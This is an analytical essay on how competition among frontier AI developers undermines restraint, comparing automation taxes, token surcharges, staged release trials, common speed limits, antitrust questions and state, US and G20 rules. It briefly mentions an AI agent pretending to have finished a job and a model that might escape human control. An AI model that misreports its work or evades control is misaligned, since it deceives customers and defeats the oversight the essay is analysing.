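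A company that holds a model back from customers can still use it to build the next one, so withholding a model does not necessarily slow development. It is still real commercial restraint, because it prevents customers from misusing the model and the company gives up revenue. But if every developer withheld its models and kept using them internally, the race would continue, and each would know less about how far ahead its rivals were. Anthropic's 14-day wait addresses this problem, but only for two weeks per model.

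*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories chose to sign, so they may not be typical. But they work inside these companies, and saying that their employers can't safely slow down alone doesn't make those employers look good.

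### What customers can see

Competition can also push developers towards safety if customers prefer safer products. Amodei thinks customers sometimes put this pressure on rivals, as new recruits do.

Competition plausibly encourages developers to fix faults that customers notice. If an AI agent pretends to have finished a job, the customer has paid for nothing, so a developer can make money by fixing the problem. But competition does little to encourage research on very unlikely disasters, because customers can't check that research.

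It is unclear whether customers pay more for a safer model. Anthropic has built its reputation on caution, and Karpf describes it as profitable for two quarters running and ahead of OpenAI. But its models are also among the most capable, and customers may be buying them for that reason. A fair test would compare sales of models with similar prices and abilities but different safety records.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but some funds had to buy them because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't think six weeks would hurt Anthropic much. The AI Futures Project's model also implies that the effect would be small.

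### Close rivals and comfortable leads

Nobody can observe how these companies would act without rivals, so the nearest substitute is to compare a company's behavior when its rivals were close with its behavior when it was well ahead.

Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for almost a week in February 2025, when several companies were about to release competing models. In 2026 it held back a much stronger model, Mythos, from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The 2013 race model from Oxford predicts this pattern, since the leader in that model takes more precautions when its lead is larger. The pattern is also consistent with Anthropic's current policy, in which the company promises to delay when it has a clear lead.

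But the models differed too, not just the developers' leads over their competitors. Tests cleared Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a week, so there was no reason to hold it longer, while Mythos may have needed four months of work regardless of how close competitors were. OpenAI's September pause also doesn't fit the pattern if the company was behind at the time, as Karpf thinks. And a company with no rivals might still release a dangerous model for the revenue, so competition isn't necessarily to blame for every early release.

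A clearer test would be a case in which a developer had a model ready for sale but considered it dangerous, while a rival was only weeks from releasing something similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been such a case if the safety staff's fears about it had proved right.

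## Which remedies could close the gap

Many proposed remedies for AI reveal what companies are doing but don't change what a company gains by going ahead. They resemble a report to the ten herders on the state of their shared pasture. Each herder could already work out that 100 animals were too many, so the report wouldn't have changed what they did, whereas a charge of 49.5 per animal would have. Information can be enough in a stag hunt, because a company that sees its rivals holding back will want to hold back too, but it achieves nothing by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains by going ahead whatever its rivals do.

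### Taxing automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies for the layoff trap, in which each firm automates too much because its rivals bear most of the lost sales. For the worked example with seven firms, their formulas give:

| Remedy | Firms automate | Best for firms jointly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| A basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| A 50% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
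| Retraining that raises recovered pay from 30% to 70% | 68% | 55% |
| Giving workers half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| An agreement among four of the firms | 50% (the other three: 65%) | 35% |
| A tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises sales by the same amount whatever a firm does, so it doesn't affect the choice between a worker and a machine. It could even widen the gap, because higher profits attract more firms, and each firm then bears less of the harm it causes. Payments only to displaced workers work better because they raise the share of lost pay those workers recover. A profit tax fails because a firm that keeps half its profit still wants that profit to be as large as possible.

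Retraining closes more than half of the gap by making layoffs less harmful, though firms automate slightly more than before. Worker shareholding helps because workers spend part of the profits in the sector. But even if workers received all the profits, firms would automate 61% of tasks. No firm would start such a scheme alone, since each unit of profit it gave away would bring back only 0.07 units in sales.

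Suppose four of the seven firms signed a binding agreement to maximise their combined profit. Compared with no automation, each would gain 0.028 per task, up from 0.016 without the agreement. The three firms outside would each gain 0.046 without giving up anything. In this example, any agreement among more than three firms would lose members, because a member would do better by leaving.

The tax works because it charges a firm for the harm it does to its rivals. Each automated task cuts the sector's sales by 0.35, and six sevenths of that loss, or 0.30, falls on other firms. Firms would still oppose the tax unless they got the money back, because it would turn each firm's gain of 0.016 per task into a loss of 0.044. If the government gave the revenue to displaced workers instead, they would spend more, so the right tax would fall to 0.21 and firms would automate about 46% of tasks. Generous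 payments might discourage people from looking for work, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a mix of payments and retraining.

The tax doesn't have to be exact. The waste grows with the square of the gap, so half the right tax would remove three quarters of the waste. Setting the tax for the wrong conditions is a bigger danger. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, the best level of automation would be 70%, and a tax of 0.30 would hold firms to 40%. Even with the revenue refunded, that would cost firms as much as the layoff trap does in the original example. If AI produced 10% more per task than a person, firms would also automate to take each other's customers, and the tax would have to rise to about 0.45. Nobody has measured how much of their pay people displaced by AI recover, so a government that set the tax today would be guessing at the right level.

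It would also have to find out how much each firm had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest mandatory reporting, payroll records and audits of what firms buy. Those would reveal that a company had dismissed half its staff. But the clearest change so far is that firms exposed to AI hire fewer young people, and payroll records don't show who a firm would have hired without AI. A new company that used AI from the start would have replaced nobody, so it might pay nothing while competing against older firms that did pay.

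If only one country taxed automation, firms could move the automated work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention border charges like those some governments use or plan for carbon. A customs office would have to estimate how much automation went into an imported service, such as a call answered overseas, which seems harder than estimating the carbon in a tonne of steel.

### Taxing AI use

It's easier to measure how much AI a customer buys than how many tasks the customer has automated. AI companies already bill many customers by the token, or small piece of text. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritise studying a surcharge on those bills. At a 10% rate, a dollar's worth of tokens would carry ten cents of tax. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers, and countries with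 no AI companies would get some revenue.

The proposed tax would do little about over-automation, because it covers only final consumption and exempts AI that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its accounts department with AI would pay no extra tax, so the tax would not discourage those layoffs. The exemption makes sense for raising revenue, because taxing businesses' inputs can distort production. Governments may need that revenue if payroll taxes shrink.

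Even without the exemption, a percentage surcharge would be too small. In the layoff example AI costs 0.30 per task, so a 10% surcharge adds 0.03, a tenth of the tax that closes the gap. If the price of AI then fell 13-fold in a year, as Epoch AI's estimate implies, the surcharge would fall to about 0.002 while the worker's lost pay stayed the same. Irwin and colleagues object to taxing computation for a similar reason, since a more efficient model might do the same work with half the computation and so incur half the tax. Their own surcharge would also shrink as AI became cheaper if it were a percentage of the price, whereas a fixed sum per token would not fall with the price.

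AI companies could also cheat by reporting fewer tokens than their models used, including hidden tokens generated during reasoning. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to keep independent counts. If a count was unreliable, the tax office would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. They concede that nobody has solved the technical problems of the first two steps, so for now the tax would depend on the inspections that companies would resist most. A business that ran an open model on its own machines would receive no bill, and finding such businesses might require a registry of advanced chips.

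Smaller countries might also struggle to keep such a tax. When European governments taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, as the EU did with its privacy and AI laws.

### Testing before release

Taxes on harm have a further problem when the harm is a disaster that may never happen. Suppose a developer would earn 100 from releasing a model. The regulator estimates a 20% chance that the model will cause 1,000 in harm to other people, while the developer estimates a 5% chance. By the regulator's estimate, the expected harm is 200 and the developer shouldn't release the model. If the law makes the developer pay for any harm afterwards, the developer expects to pay 50 and releases the model. If the developer has only 400 to lose, it expects to pay 20.

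*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) examines this kind of disagreement. A charge that the regulator sets in advance, from its own estimate, can stop a harmful release but can't also get the amount of testing right. An optimistic developer expects a trial to clear its model, so it values the trial more and wants to run it on too many people. In one case of the paper's economic model, where the chance of learning the answer rises with the square root of the number of testers, a developer that values the answer twice as much relative to the trial's cost wants four times as many testers. To correct for this, the charge would have to depend on how optimistic the developer is, but the developer would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

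One proposal is for the regulator to control testing and release directly. It would first either allow a full release or limit the AI model to a trial of a certain size. After the trial, it would approve the AI model or make the developer withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will always use the whole trial it is allowed. In the model behind this proposal, this produces the best outcome for society, even when the developer couldn't pay for the harm it might do.

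Regulators already allow limited trials in other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have since copied it. Governments have also tested self-driving cars in restricted areas before allowing them more widely.

Mandatory approval changes the incentive to race because developers can't sell untested models, but it still rewards whoever gets approval first. A larger problem is that Guerreiro and colleagues assume a release does harm in proportion to the number of users and that the developer can reverse the release. Those assumptions fit fraud or political manipulation reasonably well, but not a model that might escape human control, because a trial with 100 users could be as dangerous as one with a million. A model could also do harm inside the company before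 any trial, and frontier developers now keep their most powerful models internal.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a more optimistic view of making developers pay for harm. It argues that well-designed liability can deter an unsafe release, because a leading developer that can't put a probability on how badly the release might go can't dismiss the cost as unlikely. The disagreement is partly about how confident developers are in their own risk estimates. Liability should be a much stronger deterrent for a developer that admits it doesn't know the risk than for one that is confident the risk is tiny.

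### One speed limit for every developer

A government could also limit how fast every frontier developer advances. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the effect of such a limit in a model where each company divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on stronger models. In the model, a catastrophe at one company ruins them all. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field.

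A company will accept another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. In a race, the reduction it demands is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of companies and $r$ is the monthly cost of waiting. $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, each demands a reduction of about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, the right threshold for them together would be just $r$, or 0.25%, because none could gain on the others and together they would bear the whole danger.

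| | Computing power spent on research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| They race, but spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 16 | 54% |
| One company slows to 0.06%, the others respond | 35% (the others) | 20 (the others) | 57% |
| A common limit that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| The best common limit of any length | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

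Rules that only require more safety work lose part of their benefit, as the second row shows. Safer models make speed less dangerous, so the companies race faster.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces that behaviour. The model also leaves out customers' gains from getting better AI sooner, so it doesn't show that nearly six years of almost no research would be good for society. The comparison between one company's restraint and a common rule is more useful. One company slowing to the common pace alone achieves 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would, and the result is similar for milder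 limits.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US government's main agreement with AI developers, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI, and the president of OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of safeguards: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The accord isn't legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

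Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speed. The audits could make models safer, but the accord doesn't require companies to publish them, so rivals may learn little about one another. According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Doing so would make the audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

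In Gan's model, the contest would also end if every company published its capabilities research immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and the companies would choose to slow to the common pace. In practice, they would be tempted to publish late or withhold their best ideas. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published, and others could misuse it.

A speed limit on AI development also needs inspectors to enforce it. *Strategic Preemption* finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out and win, less stable. Inspections would therefore need to become faster as AGI came closer, because a company could gain more by cheating for a month near the end than for a year at the beginning.

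### Fewer developers, or a public one

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. Mergers reduce the pressure to put resources into speed. Limits on computing power are less reliable because, in a market with few firms, they could reduce safety work and make the race slower but more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

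They also find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its rivals should slow down. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. When one of three companies makes a small cut, its rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each company would be worth without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller. Either way, the commitment has to be hard to reverse, but Anthropic's promise to pause lasted only until the company rewrote its policy.

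A public project can help if it is both safe and fast. In the earlier illustration, two private firms each spend 25% of their budgets on speed, and the risk of disaster is 25%. Suppose a government project joins them with enough extra money to be as fast as a firm that spends 25% of its budget on speed, but with only a 2% risk of disaster if it wins. The private firms then cut their spending on speed slightly, to 24%, and the overall risk falls to about 16%. A third private firm would have raised it to 31%. If the public project had only an ordinary budget and spent a tenth of it on speed, it would win 7% of the time, and the risk would fall only to 24%. So the government would have to spend a great deal and then resist the temptation to use that money to win.

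Reducing the number of developers has drawbacks that these models leave out. A company without rivals has less reason to cut prices, and customers or staff who object to its conduct have nowhere else to go. If AI becomes as powerful as its developers expect, whoever controls the only advanced system, including a government, could also gain enormous political power. Polborn's earlier finding that extra competitors can make a race less reckless is another reason for caution, because a mistaken merger is difficult to undo.

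### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Many readers took Hardin's essay to mean that only private owners or the state could save a commons. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize in economics in 2009, found groups that had managed a commons without either. In the 1960s she studied the West Basin in California, where people pumped so much groundwater that seawater was seeping in, and the users worked out ways to settle their conflicts. Her book *Governing the Commons* added other cases, including Spanish irrigation systems, Swiss and Japanese mountain villages, and Nova Scotian fisheries.

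Ostrom listed eight features that lasting arrangements had in common. Frontier developers have some of them:

| Feature | Do frontier developers have it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on what people share and who may use it | Partly: few companies train the strongest models, but others follow months behind |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Hardly: nobody knows what pace is safe |
| Users can help change the rules | Yes for companies, very little for the public |
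| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly: outside evaluators have some access |
| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | No in the accord |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No |
| Governments let users organise themselves | Uncertain, because of antitrust law |
| Small bodies work within larger ones | Partly: companies, states and Washington have rules, but countries share few |

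Talking helped more in Ostrom's experiments than a strict prisoner's dilemma would predict. When students with shares in an experimental commons could discuss it first, their returns more than doubled. This gives some reason to expect more from meetings between developers than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect from meetings between employers. But the students had far less to gain by breaking their word than developers do.

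The villages also had advantages that AI developers lack. A village could try a rule, see whether the grass recovered, and change the rule the next year, while a first AI disaster might leave no second chance. Herders also suffered most of the damage when their pasture failed, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the companies, so even a group of developers that regulated itself well would take too much risk. Ostrom preferred decisions to be made close to the people they affect, and a worldwide disaster would affect nearly everybody.

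Her list fits the knowledge commons better. arXiv's moderators see every submission, can refuse papers and can change the monthly limit when it fails. The limit changes an author's incentive directly, because a second-rate paper now uses up one of two monthly places.

### Agreements that may be illegal

Companies that agree to slow down may be protecting a commons or forming a cartel, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. The same is true if the ten herders agree to stop at 55 animals. American courts now have to consider that distinction for AI. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint relies mainly on the events of 12 September,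 when Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs say customers would get less for their money. They object to companies agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down alone.

That remedy works only if a company can slow down alone without losing too much to its competitors. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, none of them will slow down alone, even though the lawsuit would allow it, and the lawsuit would forbid the agreement to slow down together that would help. The plaintiffs have a stronger reason to distrust a private agreement, because companies that meet to discuss speed could also discuss prices, and nobody there would represent the customers.

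Amodei foresaw the legal problem and asked the government to mediate or to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Gan notes that under existing guidance, the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of joint research and standard-setting instead of banning them outright.

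An antitrust waiver would let companies share information, but each would still gain just as much by breaking an agreement. In a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties, and enforcing those on each other would make them look even more like a cartel. A government could instead set and enforce a limit itself, so rivals would not have to police each other. It could also apply the limit only to dangerous research and leave prices to competition.

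### State, national and international rules

Most of the laws now in place ask developers for information. The trade publication The Paypers describes the state laws, and the law firm Morrison Foerster gives details of the one in Illinois:

| Rule | What it asks for | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
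| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large frontier developers | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |

The penalties are too small to act as a Pigouvian tax. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that revenue. Such a fine would do little to deter a developer that expected to gain a month's lead by breaking the rules.

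The information could still be useful. Quick incident reports let other developers fix the same fault, and whistleblowers can expose a company that hides a dangerous test result. An audit can show whether a company keeps its promises, but the company writes those promises and can weaken them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done. In a stag hunt, developers most need evidence that a rival has actually slowed down, and none of the three laws would provide it.

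The federal government has gone further, though less predictably. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers didn't get them back until 1 July. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

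The power to withdraw a model gives developers a reason not to rush a release, because they could lose weeks of sales. They would have more reason to do safety work if they knew what they had to do to pass. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Developers who don't know the standard may work on good relations with officials instead of better tests.

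Neither the US federal government nor a state can bind every developer abroad. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain plans to pursue it in 2027, when it chairs the G20. Nearly all the leading developers are based in the United States and China, which are both members, so a G20 agreement could cover more of them than any single government can. As proposed, though, the compact would mostly create shared principles and more disclosure. To change how fast companies race, governments would also have to agree on a limit, inspect each other's developers and decide what happens to a country that lets its companies cheat.
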